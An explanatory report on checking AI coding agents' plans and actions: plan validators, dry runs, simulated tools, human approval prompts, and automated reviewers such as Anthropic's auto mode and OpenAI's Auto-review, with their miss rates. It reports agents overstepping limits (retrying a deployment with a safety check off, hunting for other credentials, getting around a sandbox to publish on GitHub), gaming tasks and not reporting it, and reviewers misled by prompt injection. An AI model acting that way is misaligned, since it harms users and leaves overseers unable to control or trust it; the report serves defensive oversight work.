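where γ is the rule for what actions do. It has no value if the action's preconditions don't hold. A plan is valid if every step has a value and the last state meets the goal.

Suppose the shop's agent adds a backup and the release of the new code to its plan. At the start, the database is running and the live site reads the column. The goal is a database without the column and a live site that doesn't read it.

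| Step | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up the database | The database is running | A backup exists |
| 2. Delete the field from the code | None | The new code is ready |
| 3. Drop the column | A backup exists, and the live site does not read the column | The column is gone |
| 4. Release the new code | The new code is ready | The live site does not read the column |

Steps 1 and 2 pass. Step 3 has two preconditions, and only the backup is in place. The live site is still running the old code because the agent doesn't release the new code until step 4, so customers would see errors between steps 3 and 4. If the agent swaps those steps, every precondition holds and the final state meets the goal.

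A program called VAL does this check automatically and reports the first step that fails, along with its unmet preconditions. VAL would accept the corrected plan, which could still break the nightly export. Like a check against a program's specification, VAL's check covers only what somebody wrote down. Step 4's effect is only a claim about what the release will achieve, and it is false if the agent overlooked the nightly job. The accountant's spreadsheet isn't in the description.

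This problem remains when a model writes the description. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that model-written PDDL in one benchmark was mostly well formed but had the right meaning only 25% to 34% of the time. A person should therefore read the preconditions and effects before relying on the verdict.

Plans for real work often branch, and *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks every branch. A model writes the plan in a small formal language, and the verifier Dafny tests whether each tool call meets its preconditions, whether the plan can get stuck, and whether every path obeys the organisation's rules. In the paper's example, an airline's agent plans to look up a reservation, calculate how long ago the customer booked it, and cancel it if that was within 24 hours. The airline also requires the agent to confirm that the customer hasn't already flown any of the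 flights. No step does this, so the verifier rejects the plan before the agent calls any tools.

Someone first has to turn the airline's policy into formal rules. The researchers had a model draft them, then went through the policy clause by clause to find omissions. That effort makes sense for a service desk that handles thousands of cancellations, but less so for a migration the shop will run once.

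### Listing the changes with a dry run

In a dry run, the tool that will do the work calculates what it would change, so nobody has to describe the changes by hand. Terraform, a widely used program for setting up servers and databases from configuration files, has a plan command that compares the files with what exists and lists what it would create, alter or destroy. The list can include dangerous changes that are not obvious from the edit. For example, Terraform can change some database settings only by destroying the database and creating a new one, so a one-line edit may be listed as a replacement. A reviewer who sees a replacement listed for a production database should stop before approving the plan.

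A Terraform dry run lists the planned changes but doesn't show how they will affect people. It would show that a server will be deleted, for example, but not that another team depends on it. Some values remain unknown until the real run, which can also fail halfway for lack of permission. The dry run also executes some code, because Terraform's plug-ins have to query outside services, so the reviewer should read an untrusted configuration before starting the dry run.

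The list can also go out of date. Terraform can save a plan and later carry out exactly that plan, but it will not apply it if its own record of the system has changed in the meantime. It may not detect a change that somebody made by hand.

Databases offer something similar for queries. In PostgreSQL, putting EXPLAIN before a command shows how the database would carry it out and estimates how many rows it would find. If an agent means to delete a dozen test orders and the estimate is 48,000 rows, the command is probably wrong, though the estimate comes from stored statistics and may be off. EXPLAIN ANALYZE actually runs the command, even if it is a deletion, and a hurried reviewer could easily confuse the two. Neither form works for dropping a column, so the shop would still have to rehearse its migration on a copy of the database.

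### Letting a model play the tools

Simulation tests the agent along with its plan. In 2023, Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced ToolEmu in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*. The agent works on its task, but its tool calls go to a second model, GPT-4, which generates a plausible result from the tool's description. If the agent calls a tool to send a payment, the emulator returns a confirmation without moving any money. Another model then assesses whether the agent did anything risky, based on the record of the run.

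The researchers built 144 test cases for ToolEmu, using 36 sets of tools. Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases, according to the automatic judge. People checked the failures ToolEmu found and considered 68.8% of them realistic, so nearly a third were false alarms.

Later systems have used the same idea. Anthropic's Petri, released in 2025, has one model simulate both the user and the tools while probing another model for bad behaviour. WebDreamer, which Gu and colleagues described in 2024, is closer to plan review. Before an agent clicks anything on a website, a model predicts what each possible click would do, and the agent chooses by comparing the predictions.

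When a model simulates a database, it makes up the contents. The simulation would probably show the column being dropped without errors, because that is what usually happens, and omit an accountant who relies on that column. Simulation is therefore better for learning how an agent tends to behave, such as whether it makes a backup without being told, than for predicting what a plan will do to a particular company's data. A single good run is also weak evidence, because the agent may act differently next time.

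### How well people judge plans

People seem to find it hard to tell a flawed plan from a good one. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights, in a simulated environment. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three had flaws. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent at each step, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

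On average, about 87% of the participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted them, whether the plans were correct or flawed. One of the three flawed plans still led to the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so trust in a flawed plan wasn't always misplaced. But the currency plan put two transactions into a single step, which made the agent miss one of them every time, and no more than a fifth of these participants distrusted that plan.

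Letting people edit the plans helped a little with the currency task, where success rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. But editing lowered the average quality of all three plans that were already correct. Letting people correct the agent while it worked was more useful in one task, a trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. The agent got the trip right for 6% of people who only watched and 23% of those who could step in.

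The agent used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and the participants had little to lose. Developers reviewing plans for their own projects may well be more careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some evidence of this, reporting that users of the company's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action.

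The company takes the difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but the rejection rate can't establish it. Suppose one plan in ten has a serious flaw. Users who caught every flawed plan and turned down 32% of the sound ones for other reasons would reject

0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 32% ≈ 39%

Users who missed every flawed plan but turned down 43% of the sound ones would reject just as many:

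0.1 × 0% + 0.9 × 43% ≈ 39%

A user may reject a sound plan for many reasons, such as preferring a different design or understanding the task better after seeing the plan written out. Most permission requests, by contrast, probably concern routine commands that deserve approval. To find out how carefully people read plans, researchers would have to plant flaws in them and count how many people notice.

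### Models as plan checkers

In 2024 there was a strong case against using a language model to check plans. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argued that models should propose plans and separate verifiers should judge them, because any guarantee has to come from the verifier. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) had compared a model's verdicts on plans with those of VAL, a plan validator. The model approved 38 of 45 invalid plans. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) found that models often did worse after criticising their own answers than with their first guess. Letting a model guess many times worked well if a sound verifier picked out the correct answers.

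Part of the trouble was how researchers had worded their prompts. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro solve block-stacking puzzles, criticise its own plans and revise them up to ten times. Its initial plans solved about 56% of the puzzles. Accuracy rose to 57.5% when the researchers asked it only to evaluate each plan carefully, and to 79.5% when they told it to take each action in turn, check the preconditions and write down the resulting state. These step-by-step instructions have the model perform the checks that VAL automates, and they resemble the template that helped Opus 4.5 compare patches. Approving a bad plan was still the most common mistake.

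Newer models do far better on such puzzles. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, asked GPT-5 whether plans from a standard benchmark were valid, and it was right 99.6% of the time. When it also translated each plan into a formal model for a conventional checker, accuracy was 95.9%, excluding the 6.9% of plans for which the checker gave no usable answer. Some translations passed without fully matching the plan. Models have also improved at making plans. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of a set of planning puzzles without outside help.

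So the claim that models can't plan no longer holds for problems like these. But the puzzles state every rule and relevant fact, which a company's systems never do. GPT-5's score shows that it can apply preconditions it has been given, but not that it would check who else uses the column.

A checker also needs its own access to the facts. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested four older models, including GPT-4o, as agents on tasks where trying an impossible action ended the run. With a critic added, which was the same model reading the same history, 66% of runs ended that way, compared with 67% without it. The critic couldn't look at the current state, so it had little basis for disagreeing. The models recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts.

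Some questions about plans may stay hard for AI models longer than others. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested small open models on eight kinds of planning question. Larger models and longer reasoning helped with checking single steps and validating whole plans, but hardly at all with judging whether a given situation could ever arise. An example of this harder kind is "Could any sequence of these actions wipe the orders table?", which may matter more than "Does this plan work?" to the person who has to approve the agent's access.

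### From the approved plan to what the agent does

Even a perfect plan doesn't guarantee the right result. In 717 cases in their experiment, He, Demartini and Gadiraju rated the final plan as perfect, and the agent still got 235 of them (33%) wrong. About half of these failures came from wrong details, such as an incorrect value in an otherwise correct action.

Agents also leave out or rearrange steps. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three open models write a plan and then work with it in view but nothing to enforce it. On three of four benchmarks, the agents carried out all the planned steps in order in only 12% to 45% of runs. Agents followed longer plans less often. In simulated household tasks, they kept to 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. These figures are rough because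 the automatic check agreed only modestly with human judges, who agreed no better with each other.

The check also ignored any extra actions between the planned steps. An agent could therefore count as following its plan while doing things nobody had approved, which is what an approver has most reason to worry about.

An agent's departure from its plan is not always a fault. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent under eight settings, including altered plans and no plan. The standard plan was to find a bug, write a test that reproduces it, fix it and test the fix. Given this plan, the agent often skipped the reproducing test with three of the four models. GPT-5 mini did so mainly on easier bugs, where the test may have added little. It also ran the project's existing tests, which the plan didn't mention. Repeating the plan every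 five steps reduced violations and led to more successful repairs.

Reminders still leave the decision to the agent. Oota and colleagues enforced the plan more strictly by having a control program assign the steps. With DeepSeek-V4, success on the household tasks rose from 48% to 84% when the program split the work into subtasks and assigned them in order. It rose to 92% when the program carried out several complete plans and kept the best result. That second method is unsafe for a database migration, because the first attempt may drop a column before the program can compare results.

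Other systems examine each departure from the plan as it happens. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) describes one in which a model compares the tool the agent called with the one the plan expected. The agent may skip a lookup if it already has the information, but a call with no legitimate connection to the user's task counts as suspicious. The plan also records where each value may come from, such as the user's words or the output of a particular tool. If the shop's plan took the column's name from the owner's request, a different name from a web page would not match the plan.

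Soteria normally lets the agent depart from its plan but checks every call against the formal rules and blocks any that would break one. After a block, the agent sees the remaining steps of the plan and can try another approach. Across 207 tasks and four models, He, Desai and colleagues report no violations, while the other methods they tested complied in at most 93% of cases. The agents also completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as with the best alternative. The monitor enforces only the rules that the researchers had formalised, so the finding of no violations covers only those rules. An unplanned action that breaks none of them is allowed unless the operator turns on a stricter mode that permits only the planned steps. Soteria also stops the run if a tool returns a result that contradicts its description, because the plan was checked on the assumption that the description was correct.

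Some tools compare the record of an agent's work with its plan only after the work is finished. The rubric in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) has a model judge check each step and count every omission as a failure, even if the final output is fine. This can help a team decide how closely to watch the same agent next time, but it comes too late to prevent damage such as a deleted database column.

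An approval can also become outdated even if the agent has done nothing wrong. If the shop's owner approves the plan on Monday and the agent reaches the last step on Thursday, a colleague may have added a report that reads the column in the meantime. The owner can approve the plan on the condition that, immediately before dropping the column, the agent repeats the search for anything that reads it and confirms that the backup is recent. If either result differs from what the owner approved, the agent has to stop and ask.

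## Approving single actions before they take effect

When the web shop's agent reaches the last step of its plan, it asks to run this command:

```
bin/rails db:migrate
```

A permission prompt shows the owner the command, and the agent waits for them to allow or refuse it. The prompt is often a person's last chance to stop an action, yet it shows very little. This command applies every migration that hasn't run yet, so the prompt doesn't show which column will be deleted or from which database.

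*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that products' approval prompts mostly show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user less information than a diff or a plan would. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of file damage by agents, and the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. In 80, the user had let actions be approved automatically.

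### Why people stop reading prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, it put the figure at 97%. As with plan rejections, these rates alone can't show how carefully people read the prompts.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle approval prompts. 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the real share is probably higher, since people tend to overstate their own care. But about three quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

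Careful reading also takes time that few people have. Reading 200 prompts at half a minute each would take an hour and forty minutes of a working day.

Many users therefore grant standing permissions, which tell the agent not to ask again about a certain kind of command and stay in force long after the task they were written for. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands in June 2026. Some rules allowed every command. Far more allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete files, send data or start other programs. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the same Python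 rule among a sizable minority of its internal users.

### A dangerous command among ordinary prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured how carefully people read permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

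Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command they were shown. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including nearly all of those the testers had refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level.

With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two points. A more serious problem is that the testers may not have behaved as developers do at work. They were in a test environment set up for the study, so they had little to lose by approving. A developer whose own database is at stake may read more carefully. Part of the decline over a session may also come from people who click quickly, since they reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and may make up more of the group that saw the dangerous command late.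 Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for either side of this comparison, and any reviewer can catch more dangerous commands by refusing more commands overall.

People did better in two studies by outside researchers. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 20 people each judge twelve requests with an ordinary prompt. The participants refused 45% of the requests that broke the user's instructions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 people without software backgrounds approve or refuse each action in a simulated day of errands. These participants refused 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the user's request. But bad requests were common in both studies (half in the first and 7 of 18 in the second), which probably kept people alert. Anthropic's testers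 saw one bad request among dozens of good ones, which is closer to real work.

Yan also tested two ways of asking people less often. In one, a model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and referred the other 10 to the person, including all 7 that went too far. People then approved those 7 actions 46% of the time. So an automatic reviewer can spot every bad action and still prevent only about half of them if the person who makes the final decision often approves them.

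The other group wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who reviewed each action. The comparison is weakened because some members joined after the random assignment had ended, but the results do not support the idea that writing their own rules makes people stricter.

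### How Anthropic's auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode puts a model in the place of the person who answers prompts. It lets the agent read and search files without review, and also edit files inside the project, because the version history can restore them. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and file changes elsewhere go to the reviewer. As Anthropic first described it, the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked in two stages:

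1. A fast filter answers only whether to block the action, under instructions to lean towards blocking.
2. If the filter would block it, the model considers the same information again, this time reasoning through the case before it decides.

On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone wrongly stopped 8.5%, or about 850. Adding the second look reduced this to 0.4%, or about 40. But the second look covers only the actions that the filter stopped, so it can't catch a dangerous action that the filter let through, and it sometimes allows one that the filter had stopped. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, adding the second look raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

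That 17% is about nine actions, so few that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 10,000 actions, auto mode would then stop about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones, let the other 2 through, and block about 40 harmless ones. Those 40 blocks do little harm, because the agent receives the reason for each block and can usually find another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to step in.

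The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might mislead it, or the output of tools, which might contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic included both, the reviewer did worse on cases where the agent overstepped. When Anthropic removed the user's messages too, the reviewer missed even fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

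If the agent asks to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that name, then without the tool output, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. Anthropic has since given the reviewer some facts about the agent's environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

The company's incident logs show what it wants the reviewer to stop. One user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Another agent failed to log in to a service and began searching for other credentials. When a safety check stopped a deployment, an agent tried again with the check turned off. Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company:

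- After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
- An agent tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods, the small units in which a computing cluster runs programs, and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.
- Somebody asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent reached for a role with full control of the cloud account.

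In each of these cases, the agent was trying to do what someone had asked, and the harm came from how far it was willing to go to do it.

### When the reviewer sees the danger but misreads consent

In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the command was dangerous but decided that the user had agreed to it.

For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent asks to force-push, which replaces the branch's history on the server and can erase other people's work. The reviewer recognises this risk but wrongly treats the user's words as permission. Cleaning up could mean correcting the description or deleting a stray file, and the request doesn't mention rewriting history. The reviewer can make the same mistake when the user approved something similar earlier in the session.

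The reviewer must therefore judge separately what an action could destroy and whether the user agreed to that. The web shop's owner asked the agent to remove an unused customer field. That request clearly covers deleting the field from the code, but much less clearly covers erasing the stored values for every customer. A reviewer who can't point to words that name this effect should ask. Anthropic tried to correct the problem by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

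### How OpenAI's Auto-review works

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands. It needs approval for anything else, such as using the network. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends those requests to a second Codex agent instead of the user, but actions the sandbox allows still run without review.

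Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Auto-review approved | 713 |
| Auto-review refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Auto-review refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted somebody for all 720 requests, while Auto-review did so for only 3. The snapshot doesn't record how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous, so it can't show how safe Auto-review is.

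OpenAI measured how often Auto-review catches actions it should refuse, using test sets with known answers, most of them synthetic. Auto-review refused 90.3% of the actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions. It refused 99.3% of those caused by hostile instructions in three categories: running outside code, exposing secrets and uploading data. When OpenAI included the other categories, such as destructive deletions, that figure fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were too minor to block, and that researchers often agreed. On a third set, called MonitoringBench, Auto-review caught 96.1% of runs, but a run counted as caught if Auto-review refused any one action in it.

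The two companies made opposite choices about what the reviewer receives. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the product, the reviewer gets the agent's visible messages and tool output, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up without changing anything, but rarely does. This access should help it check where a job's name came from, but also exposes it to the agent's account of events, and models often accept reassuring claims without checking them. Nobody has published a test of both designs on the same cases of overstepping, so it isn't clear which is better.

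A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one more attempt, and Auto-review then considers it again. Unlike a standing permission, this approval doesn't extend to similar actions later.

### Why miss rates range from under 1% to 81%

Both companies measured their own products. The table lists their main results alongside those from outside groups, with recall figures converted to miss rates.

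| Reviewer | Test set | Who measured | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | Anthropic, with a vendor | 11% |
| Auto mode | 52 real cases of overstepping | Anthropic | 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Anthropic | 5.7% |
| Auto mode | Synthetic attacks, after improvements | Apollo Research, working with Anthropic | 7% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic cases of overstepping | OpenAI | 9.7% |
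| Auto-review | Synthetic hostile instructions, three categories | OpenAI | 0.7% |
| Auto mode | Ambiguous tasks, reviewed actions only | Academic researchers | 70.3% |
| Auto mode | Ambiguous tasks, all actions | Academic researchers | 81.0% |

The last two rows come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), who wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The wording ranged from exact commands to hints such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Each simulated system contained both the items the user meant and very similar ones that the agent had to leave alone, and fixed rules determined which were which.

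Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected items outside the user's request, and auto mode let 115 of them (81.0%) through, partly because it doesn't review edits to project files, which made up 93 of the 253 actions. But even among the actions it did review, it missed 64 of 91 unsafe ones and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones, a false alarm rate of 31.9%.

Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They built the test to probe the limits of what a user has authorised, whereas Anthropic's cases came from everyday work. A reviewer that judges danger well but consent badly will do well when danger settles the answer and poorly when everything depends on whose job it is. The overall rate then depends on the mix. If auto mode missed 11% of clear cases and 70% of ambiguous ones, and one dangerous action in ten was ambiguous,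 it would miss

0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 70% ≈ 17%

If half were ambiguous, it would miss about 41%. These mixes are invented, but they show how the same reviewer could earn either score.

In the test, auto mode missed 17 of 22 unsafe branch deletions and 17 of 32 unsafe job cancellations. These are ordinary tasks, and Anthropic's own examples of what auto mode should block include a vague request to clean up old branches and a request to cancel a job. The simulated systems may have been more confusing than real ones, and Anthropic has changed the reviewer since April. Even so, an approver whose agents often receive vague requests should expect a miss rate well above 17%.

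Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, spent two weeks testing auto mode against synthetic attacks. Anthropic improved the reviewer in response, and its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hostile instructions in web pages and other material could make an agent do harm. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. These results are weak evidence about which reviewer is better, because without any reviewer, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore prevented about two thirds of the attacks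 that would have succeeded, while auto mode had very few to prevent. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of agents, asked for more independent confirmation before accepting that Anthropic had solved the problem.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode may not explain the whole difference, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

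### Harmful sequences of acceptable actions

Some harm cannot be seen in any single action. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and several steps later it asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file's name looks fine. To see the problem, a reviewer has to know how the agent made the file.

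OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes cases from internal use of a model that can work for very long periods. In one, the model had been told to post results only on the company's internal Slack, but it got around the sandbox's restrictions and published them on GitHub. In another, each step could look acceptable although nobody would have approved the result. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. In a replay of a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor.

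Single-action review is still useful, since an action like dropping a database column does its damage in one step. But approving fifty actions one by one is different from approving their combined effect.

### Choosing which actions still need a person

Both companies acknowledge that their reviewers have limits. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. They add that it isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, and that it never examines what happens inside the sandbox. When auto mode launched, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the reviewer might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or if it knew too little about the environment, and advised running auto mode in isolated environments.

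Auto mode was the default for interactive terminal sessions by December 2026, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. But Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves when they involve high-stakes changes to production systems.

That advice is compatible with an experiment in which people caught just 13.6% of dangerous commands, if people read prompts carefully only when they get few of them. A team can let an automatic reviewer handle routine requests and keep prompts for the few actions that could do lasting damage. Claude Code supports this with rules that always require approval for an action or always block it, in every mode. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro block the most dangerous commands, and that one of them returns to manual approval for work that affects other teams.

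The remaining prompts should also say more. Hossain and colleagues gave four groups of 20 people different amounts of information about the same kinds of request:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
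| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The fuller prompts took people twice as long and led them to refuse slightly more harmless requests, which is acceptable for a few serious actions but not for hundreds of small ones. The difference between the last two rows may be due to chance. The arranged version also depends on a program that traces where each file came from, which detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test.

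For the web shop, a rule requiring the owner's approval before every production migration would produce one prompt instead of dozens. The prompt should state that the command will drop the customer column from the live database, how many customers have a value in it, and when the last backup finished. Those facts should come from the database and the backup system, because the agent's description may repeat the mistake the owner is trying to catch.

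## Combining the checks and deciding

By now the web shop's owner may have a scan without warnings, a model's review with no serious findings and a colleague's approval. How much these lower the risk depends on how often the agent's changes are faulty, which faults each check misses and whether all three miss the same ones.

### What a clean review is worth

Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes (2%) contain a serious fault, and the reviewer wrongly flags 10% of the sound changes. The best model on CRBugBench caught about 72% of the known bugs. A reviewer that did equally well would miss 5.6 of the 20 faults on average.

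| | Recall 72% | Recall 46% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes that pass | 5.6 | 10.8 |
| Sound changes that pass | 882 | 882 |
| Share of passed changes that are faulty | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The right-hand column is a guess at performance on private code, based on the assumption that the best model would lose 25.5 points, the largest drop that Yang, He and colleagues reported on their proprietary repositories. Under that assumption, a clean review removes about 40% of the risk, compared with about two thirds in the left-hand column.

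"Clean" here has to mean that somebody checked the findings and none turned out to be a serious fault. It can't mean an empty list, because the best model wrote about six findings per change. If the person checking wrongly dismisses the one correct finding, the real recall of the review is lower than the model's.

The same calculation works for any starting rate if we use odds instead of percentages:

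odds after a clean review = odds before × miss rate / (1 − false alarm rate)

With 72% recall, a clean review multiplies the odds by 0.28 / 0.90 ≈ 0.31, and with 46% recall, by 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.6. A clean review is less reassuring if the reviewer flags half of all sound changes. At 72% recall, it would then multiply the odds by 0.28 / 0.50 = 0.56.

| Faulty before review | After a clean review, recall 72% | After a clean review, recall 46% |
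|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.06% | 0.12% |
| 2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 7% | 13% |

The starting rate matters more than the reviewer here. A careful author's unreviewed changes (0.2%) are safer than a careless author's changes after a clean review by the better reviewer (7%).

### How much the author matters

Nobody has published rates of serious faults for every model that writes code, but Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures a related kind of bad behaviour, how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, the rates for 20 models ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

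Which company made a model is a poor guide to how often it cheats. Google's newer Gemini 4 models cheated in between 8.0% and 19.5% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% but Opus 5.5 in only 4.1%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences between models mean little. The gap between the top and bottom of the list is far too large to be chance.

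An agent can introduce a serious code fault without cheating, such as an honest mistake in a dose calculation, and some cheating harms nobody. But some of the cheating would matter a great deal to an approver. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

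The rate also depends on the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives results from the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, with 475 runs per model. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated is unreliable, because the institute found that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

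Seeing other agents cheat can also change the rate. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A starting rate measured on a single agent may therefore be far too low for the same model working in a team.

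A team's own records are probably the best source for its starting rate, but they leave out the faults that reviewers missed. If reviewers found 14 serious faults in the last 1,000 changes and their recall is about 70%, the true number was about 20.

### When two checks miss the same things

If two checks missed faults independently, we could multiply their miss rates, so two reviewers who each miss 30% would together miss 9%. In practice they usually miss more. Anthropic's study of permission prompts shows how much more in one case, because each of the 1,053 dangerous commands went to both a human tester and auto mode. Anthropic reports the totals and the two counts where only one side objected. We can get the other two counts, where both objected and where neither did, by subtraction.

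| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People refused 13.6% of the commands overall, but only 6 of the 116 that auto mode let through, or about 5%. If their refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's, we would expect them to have refused about 16 of those (116 × 13.6%). Six is a small number, but a shortfall this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

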